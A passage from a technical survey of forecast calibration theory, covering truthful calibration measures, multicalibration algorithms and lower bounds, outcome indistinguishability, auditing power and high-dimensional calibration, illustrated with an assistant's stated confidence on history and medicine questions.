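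Haghtalab and colleagues find that smooth calibration error, calibration distance and U-calibration error can also reward misreporting. The Brier score doesn't, but it fails as a measure of calibration because even correct forecasts of a fair coin score 0.25 rather than 0. They instead calculate the smooth calibration error on a random half of the rounds. The forecaster can't tell which of her past errors will count, so she gains little by misreporting later to offset them. Under this measure, the expected error from honest forecasting is within a constant factor of the lowest achievable.

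A calibration measure can make honest forecasts exactly optimal when the forecaster has to state all her forecasts before seeing any outcome. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) define such a measure in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*. For each cut-off between 0 and 1, they add up the errors of the forecasts below it and of those above it, then square the two totals. The score is the average over all cut-offs. Its expected value is the forecaster's departure from the true probabilities plus a noise term that her forecasts can't affect, so she minimizes it by stating the true probabilities.

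*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure can be exactly truthful and still reliably separate calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones. Suppose 20 days with a 50% chance of rain are followed by 20 days of certain rain, and the first 20 all happen to be dry. An honest forecaster switches from 50% to 100%, so all 20 days she forecast at 50% were dry. If she keeps saying 50%, her record looks perfect because it rained on half the days. A run of 20 dry days has only about a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and the paper uses the rarity of such cases to construct measures under which the advantage of lying shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows.

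Those measures don't protect decision-makers, because they build on smooth calibration error, which is nearly zero in the umbrella example. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) prove that protecting decision-makers conflicts with rewarding honest forecasts. If a measure bounds every listener's regret and gives a low error to correct forecasts of a fair coin, in some situations an honest forecaster gets an error of order T and a strategic one only order √T. The conflict largely disappears if a little random noise shifts each true probability. For that case they propose adding up the errors on all forecasts at or below a cut-off, taking the largest total over all cut-offs, and again using random subsets of the rounds. Before subsampling, a cut-off at 49.99% gives an error of about 250 in the umbrella example. The noise condition is plausible for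 weather, but an opponent who can set the chance of rain to exactly 50% doesn't have to satisfy it.

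## What if the user chooses the questions?

Suppose an assistant has given 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, and 800 of them were right. Half the questions were about history, where it was right 95% of the time, and half were about medicines, where it was right 65% of the time. If a user asks only about medicines, the assistant will still state 80% confidence. After 200 such questions, about 130 answers will have been right instead of the expected 160, even though the user has done nothing except choose the topic.

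### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration requires calibration within many groups of cases at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed it as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). They describe a bank that predicts who will repay a mortgage. In a poor community where few people can repay, the bank could predict the community's average repayment rate for everyone. Its predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but it would turn down the members who could repay. If the bank also has to be calibrated among those members, it must tell them apart from their neighbours.

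The groups come from a collection G of group functions. A group function g gives each case x, and possibly the forecast p made on it, a weight between 0 and 1. A question about the discovery of penicillin might count half towards history and half towards medicines. The multicalibration error is

$$\text{MCerr}_G(T) = \max_{g \in G} \; \sum_{p} \left| \sum_{t:\, p_t = p} g(x_t, p_t)\,(y_t - p_t) \right|$$

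where $x_t$ is the question in round t, $p_t$ the forecast and $y_t$ the outcome. This is the ordinary calibration error, computed within each group separately, for the group where it is largest. The assistant's error is 0 for all questions together, |475 − 400| = 75 for history and |325 − 400| = 75 for medicines, so its multicalibration error is 75.

G can contain a great many overlapping groups, but it can't contain every possible set of cases. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, you can pick out the tosses that came up heads. A forecaster who said 50% each time was badly wrong on that set, but only someone who knew the results in advance could have done better. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore count only groups that a computation of limited size, such as a small decision tree, can identify from the information available beforehand.

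### Correcting one group at a time

Their algorithm starts by giving every case a forecast of 50%. It sorts the forecasts into levels, for example ten intervals of ten percentage points each, and then repeats two steps:

1. Find a group and a level where the average forecast differs from the actual frequency by more than some tolerance, such as 0.1. Skip combinations with very few cases.
2. Shift all the forecasts in that combination by the difference.

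When no such combination is left, the algorithm replaces the forecasts in each level with their average and stops. If it started from the assistant's forecasts instead of 50%, it would lower the forecasts for the medicine answers from 80% to 65% and raise those for the history answers to 95%.

When groups overlap, it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. Lowering the forecasts for questions about medicines also lowers them for questions in Spanish about medicines, which may spoil the calibration of the Spanish group. Correcting the Spanish group may then spoil the calibration of the medicines group again.

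The proof that the algorithm stops tracks the total squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities. Suppose k cases have forecasts $p_i$ and true probabilities $q_i$, and the forecasts are too low by d on average. Shifting them all by d reduces the total by

$$\sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2 - \sum_i (q_i - p_i - d)^2 \;=\; 2d \cdot kd - kd^2 \;=\; kd^2.$$

If the forecasts are too high, d is negative and the same holds. For instance, correcting the 500 medicine answers reduces the total by 500 × 0.15² = 11.25. A correction may make another group less calibrated, but it always brings the forecasts as a whole closer to the truth. Since the total can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually end.

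The same argument limits the number of corrections. With N cases and initial forecasts of 50%, no forecast is more than 0.5 from the truth, so the total squared error starts at N/4 or less. Suppose every group contains at least a tenth of the cases, and the algorithm skips any level with less than a hundredth of its group. Each correction then covers at least N/1,000 cases and shifts their forecasts by at least 0.1, which reduces the total by at least N/100,000. There can therefore be at most 25,000 corrections, whether G contains ten groups or ten million. Finding a miscalibrated group usually takes longer when there are more groups to search, however.

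In practice the algorithm has to estimate the frequencies from a sample. Its earlier corrections determine which combinations it checks next, so it could fit chance patterns in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this with techniques from differential privacy, which add noise to the estimates so that no single data point has much influence. They also show that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. The algorithm can correct an existing model's forecasts without retraining the model, and any large change to the forecasts improves them.

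### When the adversary picks each question

A user can choose every question after studying the assistant's record so far. In the online version of multicalibration, the adversary picks a question in each round and shows it to the forecaster, who can see which groups it belongs to. The forecaster then draws a forecast at random, and the adversary picks the outcome without seeing which forecast was drawn.

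The forecaster has to keep a separate record for every group, every permitted forecast and both directions of error. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (Lee, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) treats each of these as an objective in a single game. The forecaster gives each objective a weight that grows exponentially with its error so far, so the largest errors count most. She then sets the odds of making each possible forecast so that the weighted sum of the new errors stays low, whatever the outcome.

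Good odds always exist, by the same minimax argument as in Hart's proof. If a forecaster knew the chance of the event, she could state it, and her expected error would be almost zero in every group at once.

Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration*, find the odds by solving a linear program with only two constraints, one for each outcome. An approximate solution is enough, and it can look much like Foster's rule. Suppose the user asks a question in Spanish about medicines, and the forecaster is considering 60% and 70%. For each group, she subtracts the weight for too few right answers from the weight for too many:

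| Group | At 60% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | +1 | −2 |
| Medicines | −3 | −4 |
| Spanish | +5 | +5 |
| Sum | +3 | −1 |

Only the sums matter, although the groups disagree. With these sums in place of the errors, Foster's odds have the system forecast 70% with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 and 60% with probability 0.25. If the answer is right, the expected weighted error is 0.25 × 3 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.075. It is also 0.075 if the answer is wrong, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other. This error comes from the gap between the two permitted forecasts, and a finer grid makes it smaller.

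For a general game with d objectives, Lee and colleagues prove that the largest expected total after T rounds exceeds what she could have guaranteed by moving second by at most

$$4C\sqrt{T \ln d}$$

where C is the most that any objective can change in one round. The logarithm lets her protect a very large number of groups. With 1,000 groups and 100 permitted forecasts, d is 200,000. A thousand times as many groups would raise this bound by only a quarter.

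But the bound applies to each permitted forecast separately, while the multicalibration error adds them up. With m permitted forecasts, the sum could reach about m√T. Adding T/m for rounding and choosing the best m gives an error of order $T^{3/4}$, which is worse than the $T^{2/3}$ of Foster's rule. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, gave a method whose error for each combination depends on how often that combination occurs. If it occurs n times, the error is about √n, apart from a logarithmic factor. The m forecasts then contribute at most about √(mT) in total, as in Hart's proof, and the best m again gives $T^{2/3}$. With |G| groups, and leaving out logarithms of T, the multicalibration error is of order

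$$T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log |G|}.$$

Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla (2025), in *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ1-Multicalibration*, independently reached this rate with a simpler algorithm. It runs one learning procedure for each group and another that shifts weight towards the groups that are hardest to calibrate. For a million forecasts and 1,000 groups, with constants set to one, the formula gives about 26,000, or 0.026 per forecast, compared with 0.01 for ordinary calibration with Foster's rule.

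The groups in these methods can depend on the forecast as well as the question, because the forecaster computes a separate sum for each forecast she might state. For example, one group could be all medical answers given at 90% confidence or more.

### Why no forecaster can beat $T^{2/3}$

For ordinary calibration, forecasters can achieve error slightly below $T^{2/3}$ by stating probabilities they don't believe. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that requiring calibration on three groups is enough to rule out this improvement.

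Suppose each of a million questions comes with its true probability printed on it. The probabilities are whole percentages from 25% to 75%, and each of the 51 values appears about 19,600 times. Each outcome is drawn independently with the printed probability. The forecasts divide into three groups: those too high by at least a small tolerance, those too low by at least that much, and the honest ones in between.

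The table compares the typical errors of a forecaster who always says 50% with those of one who states the printed value:

| Strategy | All questions | Too high | Too low | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 380 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 56 |
| Printed value | 2,700 | 0 | 0 | 2,700 |

The forecaster who ignores the printed values scores better on ordinary calibration, because noise adds to her error at only one forecast value instead of 51. But within the first two groups, the dishonest forecaster's errors are all in the same direction, so they add up.

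No compromise does much better. Suppose the tolerance is 0.001. If the forecaster is always dishonest, she misses by at least 0.001 on each of a million questions, or at least 1,000 in total. At least half of that is in one direction, so one of the first two groups has an expected error of at least 500. If she is always honest, she can shift each forecast by less than 0.001, which offsets at most 1,000 of the 2,700 in noise and leaves an error of at least 1,700.

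She could also try to reduce the noise by no longer giving honest forecasts for a printed value once luck brought the error there back to zero. She would then have to give dishonest forecasts for the remaining questions with that value, and their errors would build up in the other two groups. The paper proves that if she is honest, on average, on at least half of the questions with a given value, this timing can't reduce the noise there by more than a constant factor.

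For general T, the proof uses about $T^{1/3}$ printed values and a tolerance proportional to $T^{-1/3}$. The error is then at least of order $T^{2/3}$ whatever the forecaster does, which is why multicalibration is strictly harder than ordinary calibration. The questions follow a fixed cycle and nobody reacts to the forecasts, so the difficulty doesn't come from a hostile opponent.

### Groups that ignore the forecast

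Membership of those three groups depends on the forecast, unlike membership of a group defined by topic or language. With a fixed number of groups that don't depend on the forecast, multicalibration is no harder than ordinary calibration as T grows, because the forecaster can run a separate copy of her method for every combination of groups. With three such groups, for example medicines, Spanish and long questions, there are eight combinations. Long questions in Spanish about medicines go to one copy and short ones to another. Each copy handles only some of the questions, so with Dai and Fishelson's exponent of about 0.663, the guaranteed total is only about twice that of a single copy handling them all.

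This doesn't work for groups that depend on the forecast, because she would have to know her forecast before deciding which copy to use. It also becomes unwieldy as the number of groups grows. Twenty groups can have more than a million combinations, so in a game of a million rounds, most copies might get at most one question.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* shows that the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound holds again, up to logarithmic factors, with about $\log^3 T$ groups whose membership doesn't depend on the forecast. These groups can't directly show that a forecast is too high, but they can show it indirectly through comparisons between different kinds of questions.

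Suppose there are four kinds of questions, with true probabilities of 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%, and the forecaster says 35% for some of each. Her forecast is too high for the first kind and too low for the other three. To add up the sizes of these errors, you would count the first kind with a plus sign and the others with a minus sign. You can build that comparison from four others:

$$(+\,-\,-\,-) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(+\,+\,-\,-) + (+\,-\,+\,-) + (+\,-\,-\,+) - (+\,+\,+\,+)\Big]$$

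The plus signs in each pattern on the right mark one ordinary group of questions, and any minus signs mark another. If the forecaster's errors are small in all these groups, they must also be small in the comparison on the left, so she can't be giving many dishonest forecasts of 35%. The same patterns work for her other forecasts. For 50%, the comparison she has to pass is (+ + − −), which is one of the four patterns.

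With m kinds of questions instead of four, the weights needed to build any such comparison add up to only about log m. A forecaster with a small multicalibration error must therefore stay close to the true probabilities, which forces her to use many different forecasts, and she accumulates the same noise as before. The complete set has m patterns, or about $T^{1/3}$, but the paper shows that about $\log^3 T$ of them are enough for very long games. The best rate is unknown when the number of groups grows more slowly than $\log^3 T$.

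Multicalibration is harder than ordinary calibration even when nobody chooses the questions. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) considers a forecaster who learns from random examples and must then achieve an average error of ε on new ones. She needs about 1/ε³ examples if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration or a fixed number of groups. With constants set to one, an error of 0.01 requires a million examples instead of 10,000.

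### Which changes of mix are safe

Once the assistant states 95% for history and 65% for medicines, a user can't make it miscalibrated by changing the proportions of the two topics. The general guarantee follows from the definition of multicalibration error. Let w(x) be how many times as common a question x is in the user's mix as it was in the original record. If w(x) = c × g(x) for some group function g in G, then

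$$\text{calibration error in the new mix} \;\le\; c \times \text{MCerr}_G(T).$$

A user who asks only about medicines doubles that topic's share of the questions from half to all, so c is 2. The same reasoning applies to combinations of groups. If 70% of the user's questions are about medicines and 30% are about history, medicines have a weight of 1.4 and history has a weight of 0.6. The weights add up to 2, so the error again at most doubles.

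The guarantee is much weaker for small groups. If a user asks only about a topic that made up 1% of the original questions, c is 100. With the average error of 0.026 from the earlier example, the bound is then 2.6, which is useless because the average error can never exceed 1. For the same reason, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure errors relative to the size of each group and require every group to have some minimum size.

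Statisticians face the same problem when they have data on one population and want to know about another. They usually reweight the data with propensity scores, which estimate how much more common each kind of person is in the new population. That requires a sample of the new population. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, showed that multicalibration can replace this reweighting. As *HappyMap* (2023) summarises the result, a predictor that is multicalibrated for a class of possible reweightings estimates averages in the new population about as well as the best reweighting in the class. The analyst can train the predictor before knowing which population it will be used on. If the true reweighting isn't in the class, the bound in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) includes an extra term for how far the true reweighting is from the class.

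All these results assume what statisticians call covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the relation between cases and outcomes stays the same. For an assistant, this means it answers each kind of question correctly as often as before. A user who asks more questions about medicines satisfies the assumption, but one who rewords them so that the assistant misunderstands them may not. To cover the second user, the groups would have to reflect wording as well as topic.

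### The slice nobody thought of

A user can still win by finding a set of questions that the groups don't capture. Suppose half of the 500 medicine questions were about doses for adults and half were about doses for children, and the assistant got 80% of the first half right and 50% of the second. The corrected assistant says 65% for both. It is perfectly calibrated on medicines and on history, but a user who asks 200 questions about children's doses will get about 100 right answers instead of the 130 that the forecasts imply. The developers can add children's doses as a group, but the user can then look for a weak spot within it, such as doses for premature babies.

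The user has a harder time making the assistant miscalibrated if it learns the outcomes and keeps adjusting its forecasts. As long as "all questions" is one of the groups, the online methods keep the whole record nearly calibrated, whatever the user asks. If he asks only about children's doses, the forecasts will move from 65% towards 50%. To keep the assistant overconfident about children, he has to keep asking about adults too, so that the errors on the two kinds of question cancel.

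An assistant with fixed forecasts gets no such help, so its protection depends entirely on the collection of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest making the collection as rich as possible, up to every sufficiently large group that an efficient computation can identify. The user would then need more computing power than the collection allows for, or a group below the minimum size, to find one that isn't covered.

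## How much computation does it take to withstand every efficient test?

One can require forecasts to pass every test that runs within a given limit on computing power, instead of listing groups. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) defined this requirement in *Outcome Indistinguishability* and worked out how large a forecaster must be to meet it.

### Real and simulated outcomes

You can use a forecaster's probabilities to make up outcomes. If a program gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years, you can write "survived" in the patient's file with probability 0.7. If the forecasts are good, it should be hard to tell files with made-up outcomes from files with real ones.

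A distinguisher is a test that receives a case x and an outcome and outputs 1 or 0. A forecaster satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a class of distinguishers if every distinguisher A in the class outputs 1 about equally often on real outcomes y and simulated outcomes ỹ:

$$\Big|\Pr[A(x,y)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y)=1]\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

The cases come from one fixed distribution, and the difference on the left is the distinguisher's advantage. Sandroni's theorem was about tests that a real expert should pass, whereas a distinguisher has no passing threshold, and any difference between the two rates counts against the forecaster.

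A forecaster can meet this standard without knowing the true probabilities. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and the other half certain to die, but no efficient computation can tell the two halves apart. A forecast of 50% for everyone then withstands every efficient test. But Dwork and colleagues point out that efficient inspection also can't detect when such a model is wrong.

### Four levels of access

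Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits the survival program. The standard becomes stricter as the board gets more access:

| Level | What the board can use besides the case and outcome | Size of a forecaster that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No access | Nothing | About s/ε² |
| 2. Sample access | The forecast for that patient | About s/ε² |
| 3. Oracle access | The forecast for any patient it asks about | $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
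| 4. Code access | The program itself | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

Here s is the size of the largest test, q is the number of queries it makes, and d is the number of bits that describe a patient.

A test that sees the forecasts can catch errors that a test without them would miss. Suppose a forecaster predicts tosses of a fair coin, giving 100% heads for half of them and 0% for the rest, with no pattern that a simple test could detect. Half the real tosses come up heads, and so do half the tosses simulated from the forecasts, so a first-level test, which doesn't see the forecasts, finds no difference. A second-level test, which does see them, can output 1 whenever the forecast was 100% and the coin came up tails. That happens on a quarter of the real tosses and none of the simulated ones.

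### From a group to a test and back

The first level is equivalent to multiaccuracy and the second to multicalibration, both of which are requirements about groups. Multiaccuracy only requires the average forecast in each group to match the frequency of the event in that group.

The assistant in the earlier example states 80% confidence in every answer but is right 95% of the time about history and 65% about medicines, with half its questions on each topic. A distinguisher based on the medicine group outputs 1 if the question is about medicines and the answer is right. It outputs 1 on 0.5 × 0.65 = 32.5% of the real outcomes and 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.075. Dividing this by 0.5, the share of questions about medicines, gives 0.15, the gap between the assistant's stated confidence and its accuracy on medicines.

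In the other direction, any distinguisher defines two groups of cases, those where it outputs 1 if the event happens and those where it outputs 1 if the event doesn't. For example, a test might output 1 for right answers about medicines and for wrong answers about history. Suppose it outputs 1 on 35% of real outcomes and 50% of simulated ones. Its advantage of 0.15 is the sum of 0.075 from each topic, so a forecaster who is accurate in both groups passes the test.

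For the second level, the translated test also takes the forecast as input and outputs 1 only if the forecast also falls in a particular interval. This direction requires smaller advantages when the groups are smaller. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in every group that contains at least a tenth of the cases, with ten intervals, the theorem requires advantages below 0.0001.

### Building a forecaster that passes

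Dwork and colleagues construct a forecaster for any of the four levels by extending the method that corrects one group at a time. It again starts from 50% for every case. If some distinguisher has an advantage above ε, the construction changes the forecasts to

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = p(x) + \frac{\Delta}{2}\,\big[A(x,1) - A(x,0)\big]$$

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. Here Δ is the test's rate on real outcomes minus its rate on simulated ones. If the construction started from the assistant's forecasts, the medicine test would have Δ = −0.075. The bracket is 1 for questions about medicines and 0 for the others, so the update would lower the forecasts for medicines from 80% to 76.25% and leave history alone.

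The average squared distance from the true probabilities starts at no more than 1/4 and again falls with every update, here by at least 3ε²/4. So there can be at most 1/(3ε²) updates, or 33 for a tolerance ε of 0.1, however complicated the world is.

The finished forecaster is a program that carries out all the updates in turn. Dwork and colleagues measure its size in gates, the basic logical operations of a circuit. At the second level, each update adds two runs of a test, one for each possible outcome. Both runs use the current forecast the program has just computed for the case. With tests of 1,000 gates and 20 updates, the forecaster needs about 40,000 gates, plus some for arithmetic.

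At the third level, a test can also query the forecasts for other cases, which the program has not computed, so each query needs its own copy of the forecaster as it was before the update. A tolerance of 0.13 might require 20 updates. If a test makes ten queries, the forecaster contains ten copies of its first version after one update, 100 after two, and 10²⁰ after 20. At a billion copies a second, one forecast would take more than 3,000 years. This count leaves out the test's second run and the forecast for the case itself. Including them makes 21 copies per update and about 3 × 10²⁶ in total.

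At the fourth level, the tests have to grow along with the program they read. If a test needs a number of gates equal to the square of the program's size, a program of 1,000 gates grows to about a million gates after one update and a trillion after two. After 20 updates, the number of gates has more than three million digits. If the tests are instead limited to a size that grows with roughly the square root of the program's length, the program grows much more slowly, and the forecaster needs only about s/ε⁴ gates.

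### Tests that use the forecaster as a calculator

Dwork and colleagues also give evidence that no construction could avoid exponential growth at the third level. They design outcomes that are very hard to compute and a series of quick tests that together force the forecaster to compute those outcomes.

Their main example uses cliques. In a network of n people, a k-clique is a set of k people who all know each other. Each case consists of a network and a clique size, and its yes-or-no outcome depends on how many cliques of that size the network contains.

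The first test covers triangles, which are easy to count, so it counts them and checks the outcome against its count. A forecaster who is often wrong about triangles will fail, because her simulated outcomes will often differ from the real ones.

The second test covers 4-cliques, which are groups of four mutual friends. It counts them using the forecaster's triangle counts, which are reliable if the forecaster passed the first test. For each person, the test queries the forecaster for the number of triangles among that person's friends. It then adds up the answers and divides by 4, because the sum counts every 4-clique once for each member. In a group of four mutual friends, each person has one triangle among their friends, so the sum is 4 and the number of 4-cliques is 1.

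The third test counts 5-cliques from the forecaster's answers about 4-cliques, and so on. Each test takes only about n³ steps, whatever the size of the cliques, but a forecaster who passes all of them must be able to count the largest ones. Because a forecaster may still be wrong about a few networks, the tests replace each query with several queries about randomised networks and compute the correct answer from the replies.

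Computer scientists believe that the number of steps needed to count the k-cliques among n people grows like n to a power proportional to k. Under one version of this conjecture, counting the 15-cliques among 1,000 people takes at least about 10³⁰ steps, ignoring constants, while each test takes about a billion. This lower bound applies at a tolerance of ε = 1/1,500. In general, no fixed polynomial in the tests' running time and 1/ε bounds the forecaster's running time.

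A second version of the argument uses a milder assumption, BPP ≠ PSPACE, which means that some problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory have no fast solution, even if the computer can make random choices. The conclusion is also weaker, because the tolerance has to shrink as the cases get longer, and the real outcomes may take exponential time to compute.

Proving either assumption would make the corresponding lower bound unconditional. Only much faster algorithms could refute the assumptions. Counting k-cliques in time whose exponent grows more slowly than k would refute the counting version of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about logical formulas. If BPP equalled PSPACE, every problem whose solutions are easy to check would have a fast randomised algorithm.

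Dwork and colleagues conclude from the gap between the second level and the third that auditors of the risk scores often used in United States courts should at least be able to query the scoring program. Auditors with that access can run much stronger tests than auditors who only see past scores.

### Is a chat user a test of the third kind?

A chat user can query a model at will, like the medical board at the third level. This comparison is an interpretation, since Dwork and colleagues don't discuss conversations.

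The comparison depends on when the user asks questions. Dwork and colleagues prove that queries made before the test receives its case add nothing essential to the second level, provided the test keeps only a summary of fixed length. The proof replaces the test with a separate second-level test for each possible summary. A user who explores an assistant for a week, writes down its weaknesses and then uses those notes to judge its answers is therefore a second-level test. Third-level power comes from queries chosen in response to the case, such as 20 variations of the question at hand.

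A user who judges many answers together is also more powerful. Keeping the advantage below 0.001 for tests that look at one case is enough to keep it below 0.1 for tests that look at 100. But this raises the limit on the number of updates from 33 to more than 300,000, and at the third level that number appears in an exponent.

The comparison is imperfect mainly because the definition fixes a distribution of cases, while a user chooses what to ask. With a tolerance of 0.01, a forecaster can be completely wrong on 1% of the cases. A board that draws cases at random will rarely see them, but a user who finds them can ask only about them. The definition also treats the forecaster as a fixed function, so a query doesn't change later forecasts. In a conversation, each question becomes part of the text the model responds to. One could count the whole conversation as the case, but the user would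 then write part of every case.

### Finding a miscalibrated group

Even at the second level, where a small forecaster exists, finding it can be hard. The audit has to find a group on which the forecasts are wrong. This is a machine-learning problem, where the task is to take a list of questions and the errors on them and find a rule that picks out the questions with errors in one direction. According to Dwork and colleagues, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this search requires agnostic learning, which means finding nearly the best rule in a class even when no rule fits perfectly. Agnostic learning is known to be hard for many natural classes. Conversely, if a class of groups can be learned in this sense, forecasts that are multicalibrated for it can be learned too.

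The number of groups affects computation time far more than accuracy. Suppose 30 yes-or-no features describe each question, and each group is defined by requiring a yes, requiring a no or allowing either for every feature. The resulting 3³⁰ groups, about 200 trillion, raise the guaranteed multicalibration error by a factor of less than 6. But the online method by Ghuge and colleagues that achieves the best rate takes time proportional to the number of groups. For groups defined by linear functions of ten features, it would take on the order of 10³⁰ steps to make a million forecasts.

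Ghuge and colleagues also give a method that avoids going through the groups one by one. In each round, it makes a single call to an optimisation routine that finds the worst group in the record so far. The average error is then of order $T^{-1/4}$ instead of $T^{-1/3}$, or about 0.03 instead of 0.01 for a million forecasts with constants set to one. An earlier method of this type guaranteed only $T^{-1/8}$, or about 0.18. But the new guarantee holds only if the forecaster knows in advance which questions can come up, or if a small set of questions can tell all the groups apart. The first condition may fail when a user can type anything.

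*An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a more general method that needs no such conditions on the questions, but does need an online learning algorithm for the class of tests. In each round, the learner proposes a test chosen to expose as much error as possible. The forecaster then sets her odds so that this test finds almost no error, whatever the outcome. The learner's tests therefore find almost no error over the whole game. A good learner does nearly as well as the best single test in hindsight, so no single test in the class can have found much error either.

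For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster can find her odds with a short calculation. If the test gives underestimates a positive weight at a forecast of 0% and a negative weight at 100%, she repeatedly halves the range, always keeping the half in which the sign changes. Twenty halvings narrow the range to about a millionth of its original width. She then picks one of its two ends at random, using Foster's odds. If the weight is negative at 0% or positive at 100%, she can just give that forecast.

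The resulting error is at most the learner's regret plus a small tolerance, and is typically of order √T. This is consistent with the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound for multicalibration because Farina and Perdomo measure one signed total for each test, while the lower bound applies to the sum of the absolute errors at all stated probabilities. Measured by that sum, their method's error is also of order $T^{2/3}$. The method also works when outcomes arrive late or remain partly hidden, if the learner can handle such feedback.

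Farina and Perdomo show that the balancing step can't be avoided, because any efficient multicalibrated forecaster can also be used to solve it. Efficient algorithms for balancing exist, so the remaining difficulty is learning the tests. Their method helps with classes of tests that people already know how to learn, but it doesn't make the hard classes easier to learn.

Running separate copies of an ordinary calibration method for different combinations of groups is much less efficient. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that, with about log T groups, a natural class of such constructions either needs exponentially many copies or has error that grows almost as fast as T.

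Measuring miscalibration can also be hard. In *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, Qiao (2026) proves that computing the exact calibration distance is NP-hard if some cases are more common than others or if the outcomes are uncertain. For a plain record of T forecasts and outcomes, the computation is feasible and takes about T⁴ steps. An auditor who knows the distribution of cases can also approximate the distance to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time. With only samples, the auditor needs a number that grows at least with the square root of the number of possible cases. For a million possible cases and an error of 0.01, that is on the order of 100,000 samples. Estimating smooth calibration error takes about 10,000 samples, however many cases there are, and a standard linear program can compute it.

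### More than two outcomes

The halving search works because yes-or-no forecasts lie on a line. With more outcomes, a single forecast that balances all the errors can be very hard to find. Hazan and Kakade proved this by turning a calibrated forecaster into a method for solving games.

Two players each show a coin, heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. A forecaster predicts both moves, and each player then makes the best reply to her forecast of the other's move. If she says the first player will probably show heads, the second shows tails. If she predicts tails for the second player, the first shows tails too, so her forecast for the first player is wrong. The only forecast that comes true is 50% for each player. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, the pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone.

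In larger games, Hazan and Kakade let the players' replies vary smoothly with the forecast, so that a weakly calibrated forecaster's predictions must approach an equilibrium. They then pick a round at random and use its forecast as the approximate equilibrium. If the forecaster needed only polynomial time in the number of outcomes and the desired accuracy, this procedure would be a fast algorithm for finding approximate Nash equilibria in every two-player game. Computer scientists widely believe that no such algorithm exists.

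The result applies to deterministic forecasters. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) presents a randomised forecaster that needs very little computation per day. It picks at random each day from about log(d)/ε² simple forecasters, where d is now the number of possible outcomes. Each simple forecaster's prediction is how often every outcome has occurred over a recent period, and the length of that period differs between forecasters.

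This works because outcomes can't be unpredictable at every timescale. If the frequencies keep changing from one month to the next, the yearly averages are poor forecasts, but each month is more uniform than the year as a whole. Peng measures the remaining variety by its entropy, which starts no higher than log d and can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of timescales can produce large errors.

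The main cost is the number of rounds. Older methods choose from a grid of possible forecasts, which grows explosively. A forecaster who predicts rain in ten cities at once, in steps of 10%, has 11¹⁰ possible forecasts, or about 26 billion. Peng's method needs far fewer rounds when there are many outcomes, and Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, reduced the number again. For an average error of 0.1, with constants and logarithmic factors set to one, the guarantees compare as follows:

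| Possible outcomes | Grid methods, $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ | Peng, $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ | Fishelson and Mohri, $d^{1/\varepsilon}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{100}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 1,000 | $10^{1{,}000}$ | $10^{300}$ | $10^{30}$ |
| 100,000 | $10^{100{,}000}$ | $10^{500}$ | $10^{50}$ |

The last row is about the size of a language model's vocabulary, where each possible next token is an outcome.

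Fishelson and Mohri's rule is simple enough to follow by hand. It gives past days the weights 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, starting with the most recent. Suppose the first three days were sunny, rainy and rainy. The weighted share of rain is (1 + 1/3)/(1 + 1/3 + 1/5), or 87%, which the forecaster stores. The same calculation gave 75% after the second day and 0% after the first. For the fourth day, she picks one of these three stored forecasts at random using the same weights, so she says 87% with probability 0.65, 75% with probability 0.22 and 0% with probability 0.13. The rule is the same for any number of outcomes, and for many events at once, such as rain in each of d cities. For that problem, it is the first method whose number of rounds grows only polynomially with d at any fixed accuracy.

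Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2025) prove in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* that, with enough possible outcomes, the number of rounds needed to reach calibration error ε grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε, even against an oblivious adversary. This makes high accuracy impractical when there are many outcomes. For yes-or-no events, about 1/ε³ rounds are enough.

Unlike more computing power per round, a weaker requirement can remove this limit. One candidate is decision calibration, which only requires the forecasts to be reliable for people choosing between actions. Yet *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that, under a standard assumption about random systems of yes-or-no equations, no algorithm can check decision calibration in time polynomial in the number of outcomes. An assistant that only states how likely its own answer is to be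 right avoids this problem, because that is a yes-or-no forecast however many answers it could have given.

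## Can true but selected evidence push beliefs anywhere?

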